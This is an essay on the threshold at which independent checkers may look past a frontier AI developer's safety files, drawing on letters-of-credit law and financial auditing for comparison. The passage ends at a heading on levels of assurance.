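# When an independent checker may look beyond an AI developer's certified safety file

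## Safety files, attestations and what it means to look beyond them

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents about the dangers of their models and the precautions they take. Auditors, regulators and outside researchers check these documents, but most of what they read is the developer's own account of tests it chose and ran itself. At some point a checker may want to stop relying on that account and examine the test logs, talk to the staff or test the model directly. Banks, accountants and customs officers also work from papers that somebody else has vouched for, so people in trade and finance have long had to consider when a checker may look further, how much evidence that requires, how far the checker may go and who decides. AI law has only begun to address these questions.

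A developer might certify that its new model cannot give anyone material help with a biological weapon, based on a report of tests in which biologists tried to get useful guidance from the model and mostly failed. The checker has the report but not the logs, which include the prompts, the model's full answers, the graders' marks, and any crashed or discarded runs. From the report alone, the checker can see whether it gives the same number of experts throughout and whether its conclusion follows from the stated results, but not whether the tests produced those results.

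The example is invented, but there is a similar real case. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of a higher threshold, CB-2, at which a model could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

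*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, reached the same conclusion, with reservations. The reviewers noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also had doubts about an automated test on modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model got a two-hour budget for using tools, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They suspected that the model could do more than the test showed, but needed more information to be certain. They wanted a third party to see all the non-public data behind the judgment and to get answers to follow-up questions.

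### What a safety file contains

A safety file is the set of documents in which a developer sets out its risk assessments, safeguards and test results for a model. It can include four kinds of document.

A framework is a company-wide policy that sets out which dangers the developer tracks, how it tests for them and what it will do once a model reaches a given level of capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation, among others. In the invented case, the developer would have defined "material help" in its framework, so a checker who reads only the test report cannot know how much help the developer was prepared to tolerate.

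Developers publish a system card at release, covering one model or a closely related pair. It contains the tests, their results and the developer's interpretation of them. Companies use different names for these documents. Despite its title, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a report on a single model under the company-wide framework.

A risk report covers the whole company at a given date. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model and some models that only staff use. Anthropic must describe how its models could cause catastrophe, the evidence on each threat, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and then explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. What a checker has to examine therefore depends on what the company claims. The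 claim that a model cannot help with a weapon depends on capability tests. If the company claims instead that the model could help but filters block the answers, records of how the filters ran matter more than those tests.

A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where developers must make such an argument, and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its example objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million a year. The arguments connect the evidence to that objective, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. The reader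 assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues also insisted that to make a safety case, a developer must explain why following its own framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that it has followed it. A company can keep every promise in its framework and still pose too much risk if the framework's thresholds are too high. They also reported the objection that safety cases can create false assurance because an adequate one is hard to write and review.

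### Attestation

An attestation is a statement by a responsible person or company that a safety file is true and complete, with consequences if it is not. Developers vouch for their files in weaker and stronger ways, and many apparent attestations lack either the statement or the consequences.

The strongest form of attestation is a signed certification to an authority. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments, proposes that developers certify to a public agency each year that they have complied with their safety frameworks, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. A misrepresentation is material if it is large enough to change a reader's decision. Under this proposal, a developer would certify its compliance with a policy, whereas the certificate in the invented case covers what the model can or cannot do.

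A legal ban on false statements makes the developer liable for what it publishes, but does not require any named person to sign a declaration that nothing is missing. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the law exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

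In plain publication, a company puts out a document under its own name, and the main penalty for error is embarrassment. Frameworks, system cards and risk reports began this way. As of December 2026, developers still mostly provide publications of this kind, although bans on false statements, like California's, cover some of the contents. Internal sign-off adds limited assurance. Anthropic's policy requires its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, to approve each risk report and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, but it does not require them to swear to anyone outside the company that the report is true.

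On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior officers of six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits their companies to internal controls and outside audits. As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets up no government certification. The executives who signed it did not vouch for the contents of any safety file.

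### Who the checkers are

A checker is any outside party that reviews the file. Checkers have very different jobs, and treating them alike causes much confusion about access.

A hired auditor works for the company and reports to those who run it. Six AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Under their accord, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the findings (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

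California law and the proposed US FRONTIER Act provide for another kind of checker, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government approves to assess AI developers. The approval gives outsiders some reason to trust the assessor's competence beyond the fact that the developer chose it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a time, with access closer to an employee's, and can watch how safeguards run between reports. A public authority, such as a regulator, checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and may have the power to compel answers, which no contractor has.

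Many checkers have no special position. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 worked from public documents, as journalists and most academics do. These checkers can warn the public, but developers don't have to reply to them.

A company may want different checkers for different jobs. Anthropic provides for outside experts to comment publicly on a risk report's information and reasoning, and on any key claims they disagree with. About once a year, it separately commissions a third party to review whether it followed its policy's main procedures. That reviewer could find that Anthropic followed them all without forming a view on whether its models are dangerous.

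### Is the file complete, is it true, and does it prove enough?

Completeness is the easiest of these to check, at least in part, because a checker can compare a risk report with the list of required contents and mark what is absent. This is review on the face, which means checking only whether the documents are complete, consistent and in the required form. It can catch a missing section or two figures that disagree, but not a test that the developer ran and left out because it disliked the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should see non-public material partly because outsiders who have only public information can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld its bad results.

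A safety file is true if its statements match the facts. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider with only a description of the filters would have had little chance of finding this gap, because such a description can accurately explain how a filter works without specifying which conversations pass through it. To find that out, the outsider could check the traffic records.

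A file can also be complete and true but still not adequately support its conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI systems automating research and development. The original version of the review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk (METR, 2026). METR objected to the argument, which a checker can do without accusing anyone of a false statement. METR then prepared an updated review, anticipating changes to the report's text, so in this case the developer could respond by fixing the file.

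A checker can often find grounds for doubting a safety claim in the file but needs evidence from outside it to settle the doubt. The RNA test is an example. The reviewers found the model's token allowance in the public documents, and from that they could reasonably say that the test might understate the model's ability. To learn whether it does, somebody has to run the test again with a larger allowance. A checker confined to the file can therefore say with some confidence that a claim is not proven, but will find it much harder to conclude that the model is unsafe or that it is safe after all.

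*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes that reviewers give separate marks for a document's quality and for confidence in its evidence. This is sensible because, with a single mark, readers could mistake the grade of a well-organised report with inaccessible evidence for a finding about the model. Brundage and colleagues made a related distinction between verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company. Their idea of an audit includes both, at levels of assurance that differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

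### Steps beyond the file

Looking beyond the file means seeking evidence that the developer did not put in it. A checker can do this through the steps below, which run roughly from least to most intrusive.

1. A written question. The developer composes the answer and decides how much to put in it. In August 2026 a US congressman wrote to Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions.

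2. Underlying records, such as test logs, internal reviews and minutes of decisions. For its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by AI models, METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. Records of this kind usually predate the checker's question, so nobody wrote them to answer it, although the developer may still choose which ones to hand over.

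3. Interviews with staff. METR used these in the same review. An interviewer can follow up a vague answer on the spot and can learn things that nobody wrote down.

4. Repeating the developer's tests. Buhl and colleagues included the evaluation script, the code that runs a test, in the evidence for a safety case. With the script and access to the model, a checker can find out whether the published score comes up again. If the test was badly designed, the repeat will be badly designed too.

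5. New tests, which the checker designs. For an exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. As METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records, this included the models' raw chains of thought, the working text that a model produces on the way to an answer.

6. Inspection of systems. Here the checker examines the training process, the inside of the model or the safeguards as they run. This is the step at which an outsider could see for certain which traffic goes through a weapons filter.

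The order roughly follows how much control over the evidence the developer gives up, though a week of interviews may burden a company more than one rerun of a script. Checkers also combine steps, as METR did when it used written answers, internal documents and interviews for one review. The starting point depends on which file the checker was given. Anthropic's external reviewers are given an unredacted report as their file, but a member of the public would have to look beyond the file to see one.

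### The parts of a threshold

A threshold is the condition that must be met before a checker may look beyond the file. Without a threshold, the checker has routine access, which is a right to look without first showing grounds for suspicion. Any threshold has four parts, and a rule that leaves one of them unspecified is likely to cause disputes about it later.

In the biological-weapon example, a former employee might tell the checker that graders discarded several runs in which the model did well. That report is the trigger, the kind of fact that can meet the threshold. An incident or a contradiction within the file could also be a trigger. The standard of evidence is how strongly the available facts must point to a problem. One person's unsupported word may be enough, or the checker may have to show that the discarding probably happened. The permitted scope determines whether the checker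 gets the logs of that one test, the logs of every biology test, or permission to run new tests. Finally, someone has to decide whether the condition is met, and it matters a great deal whether that is the checker, the developer, a regulator or a court.

Anthropic's policy contains a rule that can be broken down in this way, although it governs when an outside review must begin, not how deep it may go. The trigger is a risk report that covers "highly capable" models and is also "significantly redacted", in which case Anthropic must commission a full external review. The standard for redaction is whether so much has been removed that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the company. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, can decide that a report meets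 this standard. The scope of the review is a nearly unredacted report and, Anthropic expects, some time spent on follow-up questions.

"Highly capable" refers only to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. This rule would therefore not oblige Anthropic to bring in a reviewer if a report on less capable models had heavy redactions in its section on biological weapons, though the Trust could still request a review without any trigger.

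## Letters of credit: checking documents and nothing else

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who hands over a stated set of documents. Traders use it when they don't know each other well but both trust the bank. The seller wants the money to be safe before shipping, and the buyer wants the goods to be on their way before paying. The bank never sees the goods and judges the documents almost entirely on their face. Courts have argued since at least the 1940s about the rare cases in which it may consider anything else.

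Suppose a British retailer buys 10,000 electric heaters from a factory in Vietnam for $500,000. At the retailer's request, its bank issues a letter of credit, promising to pay the factory that sum if it presents the following papers: an invoice, a packing list, an insurance certificate and a bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo) dated no later than 31 May. The retailer will need the bill of lading to collect the heaters at the port, so the factory keeps it until presenting the papers for payment.

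The factory ships on 28 May and presents its papers on Monday 8 June. The bank has until the end of Monday 15 June to examine them. If they are in order, it pays the factory $500,000, collects the same sum and a fee from the retailer, and passes the papers on. In July the retailer opens the boxes and finds that 2,000 of the heaters, worth $100,000, do not work. It can sue the factory for breach of contract, but it has no claim against the bank, which did what it promised. Even if the retailer had learned of the fault on 10 June and telephoned the bank at once, the bank would almost certainly have had to pay.

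### The independence principle

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a private business organisation, writes the rules that letters of credit normally incorporate. The current version is the *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), or UCP 600. Under article 4, a letter of credit is a separate transaction from the sale behind it, and the sale contract does not bind the bank even if the letter mentions it. Lawyers call this the independence or autonomy principle.

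Under article 5, banks deal with documents, not goods. Article 14 requires the bank to decide "on the basis of the documents alone" whether they appear on their face to comply, and gives it at most five banking days after the day of presentation. If a letter contains a condition but names no document to prove it, the bank must ignore the condition, so a line in the retailer's letter requiring "heaters in good working order" would have no effect. Article 34 frees the bank from responsibility for the accuracy or genuineness of any document, and for the quality or existence of the goods.

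The rules also restrict how a bank may refuse. Article 16 requires it to send a single notice, by the close of the fifth banking day, listing every discrepancy, meaning every way the papers fail to comply. If it does not, it loses the right to argue that the papers were defective. A bank that wants to escape a bad deal therefore cannot object to the packing list and then, once the factory has corrected it, object to the insurance certificate.

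### Strict compliance

Lawyers have traditionally held that the documents must comply strictly with the letter of credit, so even a small discrepancy is grounds for refusing payment. If the bill of lading in the example were dated 2 June, the bank could refuse to pay, even though the two-day delay would not harm the retailer, which will not sell any heaters before October.

The phrase "strict compliance" does not appear in UCP 600, and the ICC's *Reducing discrepancy rates under Documentary Credits* (2022) treats the belief that documents must strictly comply as a common misunderstanding. Under article 14, details in different documents need not be identical but must not conflict. For example, the packing list can describe the heaters more loosely than the invoice, but it cannot give 1,000 cartons if the bill of lading gives 990.

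Even under this milder standard, banks refuse between 65% and 80% of presentations the first time, according to the ICC briefing. Fornt (2025), in *25 tips to avoid common documentary credit issues*, repeats the estimate and adds that the parties often resolve these refusals quickly. The estimate is uncertain, since the ICC admitted in 2010 that the industry lacked comprehensive statistics on trade finance. *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*, a commentary on research by the legal scholar Ronald Mann, describes better evidence. Mann checked the papers in 500 randomly selected transactions against the terms of each letter, and found that sellers routinely presented defective papers and that buyers and banks routinely waived the defects.

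Banks are to blame for some refusals. The ICC attributes invalid refusals partly to examiners who don't know the rules and to unclear letters of credit. It also reports a common complaint that some banks depend on the fees they charge for handling discrepancies.

A buyer that is happy with the deal waives defects in the seller's documents, such as a late date or a missing signature, and the bank pays. If the buyer is unhappy, it can usually refuse lawfully because of such a defect. Mann (2000), in *The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions*, concluded that sellers largely lack the absolute right to payment they are supposed to have. Copying the system may therefore provide less certainty than expected.

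### The fraud exception

A seller's documents can be in perfect order even when the seller has committed fraud. In *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), a New York case, a buyer alleged that the seller had shipped "worthless rubbish" and asked the court to stop the bank from paying. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that the allegation was true. On that basis, he refused to let the independence principle protect the seller, because the buyer had told the bank of the fraud before the documents arrived. He did not have to decide how much proof a buyer needs when the seller denies the allegation, which is the subject of most of the later English argument.

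The leading English decision is the Court of Appeal's *Edward Owen Engineering Ltd v Barclays Bank International Ltd* (1978). An English company agreed to put up glasshouses in Libya for £502,030. Through Barclays, it provided a performance guarantee for £50,203, a tenth of the price. A performance guarantee is a bank's promise to pay if the customer claims that the supplier has defaulted. Barclays agreed to pay "on demand without proof or conditions". The company said the contract required the Libyan customer to open a confirmed letter of credit. The customer never did, so the company treated the contract as over, but the customer still claimed the guaranteed sum.

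The judges treated the guarantee like a letter of credit and refused to stop payment. Lord Justice Browne was prepared to assume that the customer had broken the contract, but thought that this came nowhere near proving fraud, which had to be "very clearly established". The company also said that it could not realistically sue in Libya because its people would not get visas, but this did not change the result.

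In *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada*, a 1982 House of Lords case, a shipping agent acting alone had put a false date on the bill of lading, according to Quimbee's summary. Lord Diplock confined the fraud exception to a seller who presents documents with material statements "that to his knowledge are untrue", words the Privy Council later quoted in *Alternative Power Solution Limited v Central Electricity Board and another* (2014). This seller had not known the date was false, so the exception did not excuse the bank from paying. The seller's side still recovered only part of the money, because the rest of the price was a disguised currency exchange, which British law made unenforceable.

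When a buyer asks an English court to stop payment before a full trial, judges now use Lord Justice Ackner's wording from *United Trading v Allied Arab Bank* (1985). They ask whether it is seriously arguable that, on the available material, the only realistic inference is that the party demanding payment could not honestly have believed in its claim. The Privy Council adopted this test in 2014 and also required the buyer to show that the bank was aware of the fraud. It stressed that the test is much stricter than the ordinary one for a temporary injunction, under which a claimant need only show a serious issue to be tried.

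In the 2014 case, Mauritius's state electricity board had bought 660,000 energy-saving lamps for US$763,725. The contract gave the board the right to inspect the lamps at the factory, but they left China without an inspection. The first judge held that the bank had a duty to find out whether the inspection had taken place, and stopped the payment because there was an arguable case of attempted fraud. The Privy Council reversed the decision because, as far as the bank knew, this was a contract dispute between buyer and seller, which did not concern the bank.

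A buyer who proves enough can still lose on the balance of convenience, the court's comparison of the harm from granting an injunction with the harm from refusing it. Mr Justice Kerr explained in an earlier case that an injunction is hard to justify because the buyer has no complaint against a bank that is entitled to pay, and can recover the money afterwards from a bank that is not, since banks can usually afford to repay it. Mondaq's *Once again no injunction restraining payment against fraudulent demand under demand guarantee* describes a dispute over a £3.8 million guarantee in which the judge found that a company called Tetronics met both parts of the fraud test, but still declined to keep the injunction in place.

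### What a bank may do and what a court needs

Discussions of the fraud exception often confuse a bank's decision whether to pay with a court's decision whether to forbid payment. In England, a bank should not pay if it knows that the documents are forged or the demand is dishonest, but it must pay if it only suspects this. It has no duty to investigate an allegation, so a customer who alleges fraud must give the bank proof.

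American law gives the bank more discretion. Section 5-109 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that the states enact, covers documents that are forged or "materially fraudulent" and payments that would help the seller commit a material fraud. *Fraud and forgery* (New York State Senate, 2014), the New York version, still requires the bank to pay certain innocent parties, such as another bank that has already paid out in good faith. If anyone else demands payment, a bank acting in good faith may pay or refuse. But the right to refuse depends on there really being a forgery or fraud, so a bank that refuses on a hunch and turns out to be wrong has broken its promise to pay.

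An American court may stop the payment only if the buyer is more likely than not to succeed in proving forgery or material fraud. The court must also find that anyone the order might hurt is adequately protected against loss, that the buyer meets the state's usual conditions for an injunction, and that the law on drafts the bank has already accepted does not forbid the order. "More likely than not" looks easier to meet than "the only realistic inference", though the requirement to protect others can make an order expensive. The American text also covers a fraudulent document whether or not the seller knew about it. The false date in *United City Merchants* might therefore have counted in New York, if a court had thought it material.

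Neither country's rule gives the bank a right to investigate. Meeting the threshold only allows the bank to withhold payment based on evidence that someone else has brought to it. However strong its suspicions, the bank cannot demand the factory's quality records or send someone to open a container. By contrast, the purpose of a threshold for looking beyond an AI safety file would be to let the checker obtain evidence.

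### Inspection certificates

Buyers who want the goods inspected arrange it in advance and make the result one of the documents the bank checks. The heater retailer could require a certificate from a named inspection company stating that it picked 20 heaters at random before loading and that all 20 worked. If 2,000 of the 10,000 heaters were faulty, each one picked would have an 80% chance of working, and the chance of all 20 working would be 0.8^20, or about 1%. The factory would very probably fail to get the certificate and so would not be paid. The bank would still only read the certificate and check the name and the wording.

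The retailer has to draft this requirement carefully. If the letter asks only for a certificate from an "independent" or "qualified" inspector, article 3 of UCP 600 allows anyone except the seller to issue it, including a friend of the factory owner. If the letter does not specify who must issue the certificate or what it must state, the bank will accept under article 14 any paper that appears to serve the purpose and does not conflict with the other documents, even if the signer only glanced at the cartons.

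Once a bank has issued a letter of credit, the buyer cannot add a required document without the seller's consent. The Mauritian board's letter did not require an inspection certificate, and when the board tried to add one a month after the letter was issued, the seller refused. The board had a contractual right to inspect but could not make payment depend on the inspection.

So someone often does inspect the goods as a matter of routine, without first having to suspect anyone. The bank can confine itself to the documents partly because the buyer was free to send an inspector. An AI regulator with few technical staff could similarly require a report from an outside evaluator and check that report on its face. It would have to specify who may write the report, which tests and records the evaluator must have seen, and what the report must state. If it asked only for an "independent assessment",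 it would make the same mistake as a buyer who leaves such details out.

### Do the reasons for the high threshold apply to AI?

The first reason judges give for the high threshold is the need for prompt payment. Kerr called banks' irrevocable promises the "life-blood of international commerce", and feared that court interference would damage trust in trade. Other people lend against these promises. In the Mauritian case the manufacturer had apparently already sold its right to payment for cash, so an injunction could have disrupted a deal with a financier who knew nothing about the lamps.

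A bank has to accept or refuse the documents within five banking days, so further inquiry would hold up the money. Nobody lends against a system card, although a late launch can cost a developer a lot of money. An AI checker can often read the logs while the model is in use, as it would when reviewing one of Anthropic's periodic risk reports. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to limit how long a review may delay a release, but a poor one for limiting what the reviewer may read.

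The second defence is that banks know little about goods or merchants' quarrels. In *Edward Owen* Lord Denning said that banks would "rarely, if ever" be able to know whether a demand was honest. A document examiner at the retailer's bank does not know how to test a heater. But a developer or government hires an AI evaluator because the evaluator can design a biology test or spot a weak one. The evaluator lacks information that the developer has, such as the discarded runs or the full model outputs. That ignorance is a poor reason to withhold the records, since the records would remedy it.

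Last, the merchants chose the risk and could charge for it. Lord Denning observed that a wise supplier would allow for the danger of an unjustified demand when quoting its price. The heater retailer could likewise have asked for a discount, insisted on a certificate or bought elsewhere. A company that buys access to an AI model has some of these options, but the people a biological weapon might kill have none, since they have no contract with the developer and are paid nothing for bearing the risk. Merchants can also sue afterwards, but a lawsuit is of little use against a catastrophe.

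### What developers could gain from a similar rule

The best argument for treating safety files like shipping documents is that a developer could find out in advance which documents would satisfy the checker and by what date it would hear any objection. It could then plan a release around that date. The developer would also have some protection against an official with a grudge, who could otherwise use a vague doubt as a pretext to hold up a model or go through the company's trade secrets.

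The worry about pretexts is serious. According to *A Comparative Analysis of the Standard of Fraud Required*, some commentators want to confine the fraud rule to egregious cases because ordinary contract disputes can be hard to tell apart from fraud claims. The Mauritian board complained for weeks about inspections and brand names before the dispute turned into an allegation of fraud. Arguments over AI tests could also turn into fraud allegations. If an evaluator thinks a test was too easy, that is a technical disagreement, and it would be unfair to treat it as evidence that the developer lied.

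Article 16 answers part of this worry without limiting the evidence anyone may examine. AI rules could likewise require a checker that wants to block a release to state all its objections at once and by a deadline, with an exception for facts the developer had concealed. The documents-only rule gives less protection than it seems to, because banks refuse most first presentations for defects in the documents alone. A hostile checker could probably find a missing table or two inconsistent figures in almost any long safety file.

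The objections to copying the rest of the system are stronger. A seller's bundle usually contains papers from other parties: the carrier's bill of lading, the insurer's certificate and sometimes an inspector's report. These parties can lie or make mistakes, but the seller does not control them. A developer writes most of its safety file itself, so comparing one part with another mainly tests whether its own staff were consistent.

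The rule in *United City Merchants* would also produce odd results if applied to safety files. Suppose a contractor runs a developer's biology tests and discards the worst runs without telling anyone. The developer is as innocent as the seller in *United City Merchants*, so its file would still pass under the English rule. That rule is defensible for deciding whether an honest seller should be paid, but a safety file is meant to show whether a model is dangerous, and a false result is just as misleading whoever falsified it.

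When a safety file is wrong, often nobody has falsified it. Anthropic's biological-weapon filters failed to cover contractors' traffic for eleven months, and as far as is publicly known, nobody intended to deceive anyone. A checker that had to wait for signs of dishonesty would have had no reason to ask for the traffic records.

A fraud threshold would fail even against a dishonest developer. The heater retailer can gather evidence without the bank's help, by sending an inspector before shipment or opening the boxes when they arrive. But a checker who suspects that a developer discarded bad runs usually has to see the logs to find out, so it usually could not show beforehand that dishonesty was the only realistic inference.

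## Financial audit: trusting records until there is reason to doubt them

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. Even a modest company's accounts are based on thousands of invoices, contracts and bank statements, and no auditor could trace them all to their origin. Auditors therefore accept records as genuine unless they have a reason not to. A bank under a letter of credit makes much the same assumption, but an auditor who finds a reason for doubt must investigate it. Auditors must also make some checks outside the client's papers even when nobody suspects anything.

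### The presumption that records are genuine

From 1890 to 1893, the manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill in England hid losses by overstating its year-end stock of cotton and yarn. The auditors took the value of the stock from a journal whose summary the manager had signed, and entered it in the balance sheet "as per manager's certificate". They checked that the summary agreed with the detailed accounts in the journal, but did not test those accounts. Other books showed how much cotton the mill had bought and how much yarn it had sold. In a judgment quoted at length in the Hawke's Bay Herald's *The Duties of Auditors*, the court acknowledged that comparing these books with the journal would have exposed the fraud.

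A trial judge ordered a company's auditors to compensate it for dividends it had paid out of profits it never earned. The Court of Appeal reversed the order in 1896, holding that auditors have no duty to count stock and could rely on a competent, trusted manager as long as nothing had made them suspicious. Lord Justice Lopes wrote, in a passage reprinted in Going Concern's *#TBT*, that an auditor is "a watchdog not a bloodhound" and may believe "tried servants of the company" if he takes reasonable care. The Supreme Court of Canada later applied the same standard to the auditors of a company whose cashier had stolen from it for nearly six years. The auditors had not compared the bank's daily deposit slips with the cash book, but the court held that they did not have to do so without grounds for suspicion.

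This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the mill's auditors had no duty to compare the books until they had grounds for suspicion, and comparing the books could have given them those grounds. An AI checker would face the same problem with test logs if it needed grounds to suspect fraud before it could examine them.

More than 130 jurisdictions use the auditing standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its standard on fraud, ISA 240, used to state that an auditor "may accept records and documents as genuine" without reason to believe the contrary. The board deleted that sentence when it revised the standard in 2025, but the presumption remains in ISA 200, the standard on an auditor's overall objectives. The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that the sentence repeated the principle in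 ISA 200, and that the board wanted to avoid undermining the duty to investigate doubtful documents.

The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) reports that accounting firms and professional bodies feared readers would take the deletion to mean that auditors now had to authenticate more documents. Regulators thought the board should have removed the principle from ISA 200 as well. In August 2026 the board proposed to do that, according to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter. Under the draft, auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every record. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final text. With the proposed 18 months' notice, the change would take effect in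 about mid-2029.

The revised ISA 240 and its British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so auditors are still using the old text in early December 2026. For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, the first audit under the new text will cover 2027.

### What an auditor must do with a doubt

The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* requires an auditor to investigate further if conditions suggest that a document "may not be authentic" or that someone has changed its terms without telling the auditor. Possible signs include duplicated serial numbers, an unfamiliar logo, or an electronic file edited after its supposed completion date. The auditor can then question managers or the third party named in the document, bring in an expert, or use software that tests authenticity.

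This threshold is far lower than the English test for stopping a bank payment, under which dishonesty must be the only realistic inference. The auditor also decides alone whether the facts meet the threshold. These differences make sense because meeting the threshold only leads to more work by the auditor, whereas a court order stopping payment deprives a seller of money. But auditors have no duty to run procedures designed to detect forgeries, so they may never have reason to investigate a good one.

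Auditors must also show professional scepticism, which means having a questioning mind, staying alert to signs of misstatement and assessing evidence critically. The old ISA 240 required this "notwithstanding" their past experience of the managers' honesty. The board dropped the phrase because it wanted auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". Some respondents objected that the phrase was a useful reminder to put old impressions aside. The revised standard also requires auditors to investigate inconsistent answers from anyone in the company, including when two managers contradict each other.

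The board rejected a proposal to require a "suspicious mindset" because it would have blurred the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one, in which investigators look for wrongdoing. Auditors cannot search premises or seize documents, but they can treat obstruction as evidence. In one example in the revised standard, management makes it hard to reach records, staff and customers, and the auditor in charge treats this as a possible sign of concealed fraud.

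### Checks that need no suspicion

Auditors learned the limits of good paperwork from McKesson and Robbins, an American drug company. Its president, Philip Musica, who went by the name F. Donald Coster, kept excellent records of a trade in crude drugs through Canada that did not exist. TIME's *ACCOUNTING* reported that when the truth came out, a man from the company's auditors, Price, Waterhouse, exclaimed that the trade was "the best-run department in the business".

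The scandal broke in December 1938. TIME put the fictitious stock at $18 million. The usual figure is about $19 million in fictitious assets, of which some $10 million was stock and $9 million was debts from customers, out of total assets of $87 million. The auditors testified that five Canadian suppliers had sent letters directly to their offices confirming how much stock they held for the company, but that stock did not exist. Nobody from the audit firm had gone to look at the drugs, and the practice of the time did not require it.

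By the time the US securities regulator, the SEC (1940), had held hearings and produced a 501-page report, the American accounting profession had changed its procedures. Under the new rules, described in *Statements on Auditing Procedure*, auditors could attend the client's stock-taking, watch how the staff counted and ask for test counts in front of them. Auditors also began to write routinely to a client's debtors to ask whether they owed the sums in the books. These checks became standard where they were practicable and the sums were material. The client still does the counting, but an auditor who skips a check has to justify giving an opinion without it.

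So the old rule that auditors need not take stock survived only in part. Auditors could still presume that most papers were genuine, but they had to check stock and debts against evidence from outside the books, because false entries for these are easy to make and hard to detect from the books alone. Modern auditors also routinely examine some of a company's internal records. The IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) mentions tests of journal entries, the individual bookkeeping entries that managers might use to bypass the company's controls. Auditors also normally presume a risk of fraud in reported revenue, and they vary their procedures so that the client cannot predict them all.

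Routine confirmation failed at Wirecard, a German payments company. Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion (about $2.1 billion) in trust accounts at Asian banks. That was about a quarter of its balance sheet, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Wirecard crashes 40% as search for missing US$2.1 bil turns to Philippines* (2020). Wirecard said in 2019 that the balances had moved from Singapore to the Philippines, and its auditor, EY, saw what looked like statements from the Philippine accounts. But in June 2020 the two Philippine banks told EY they could not match the account numbers to any account, Philstar (2020) reported. One of them, BDO, said that a document presented as proof of an account there carried forged signatures of its officers.

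The company had been worth €24.6 billion in September 2018. On 19 June 2020, the day after it admitted that EY could not find the money, it was worth about €3.4 billion, according to Fortune (2020).

EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving people at several institutions in different countries. That is a partial defence, because a confirmation is only as reliable as the person who gives it. But Fortune also reported that OCBC, the Singapore bank, later said neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had such an account there. EY would probably have uncovered the lie sooner if it had asked the right people at OCBC. The banks exposed the fraud once they examined the documents themselves. BPI, the other Philippine bank, said that EY had shown it a document that supposedly proved Wirecard was a client, and that it had found the document to be spurious.

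An auditor therefore needs to choose whom to ask, find the address independently and receive the answer directly. McKesson's auditors received their letters directly, but from sham suppliers, so it also matters whether the person confirming is real and independent of the client. The IAASB is revising its standard on external confirmations, ISA 505, and expects to finish in early 2028.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

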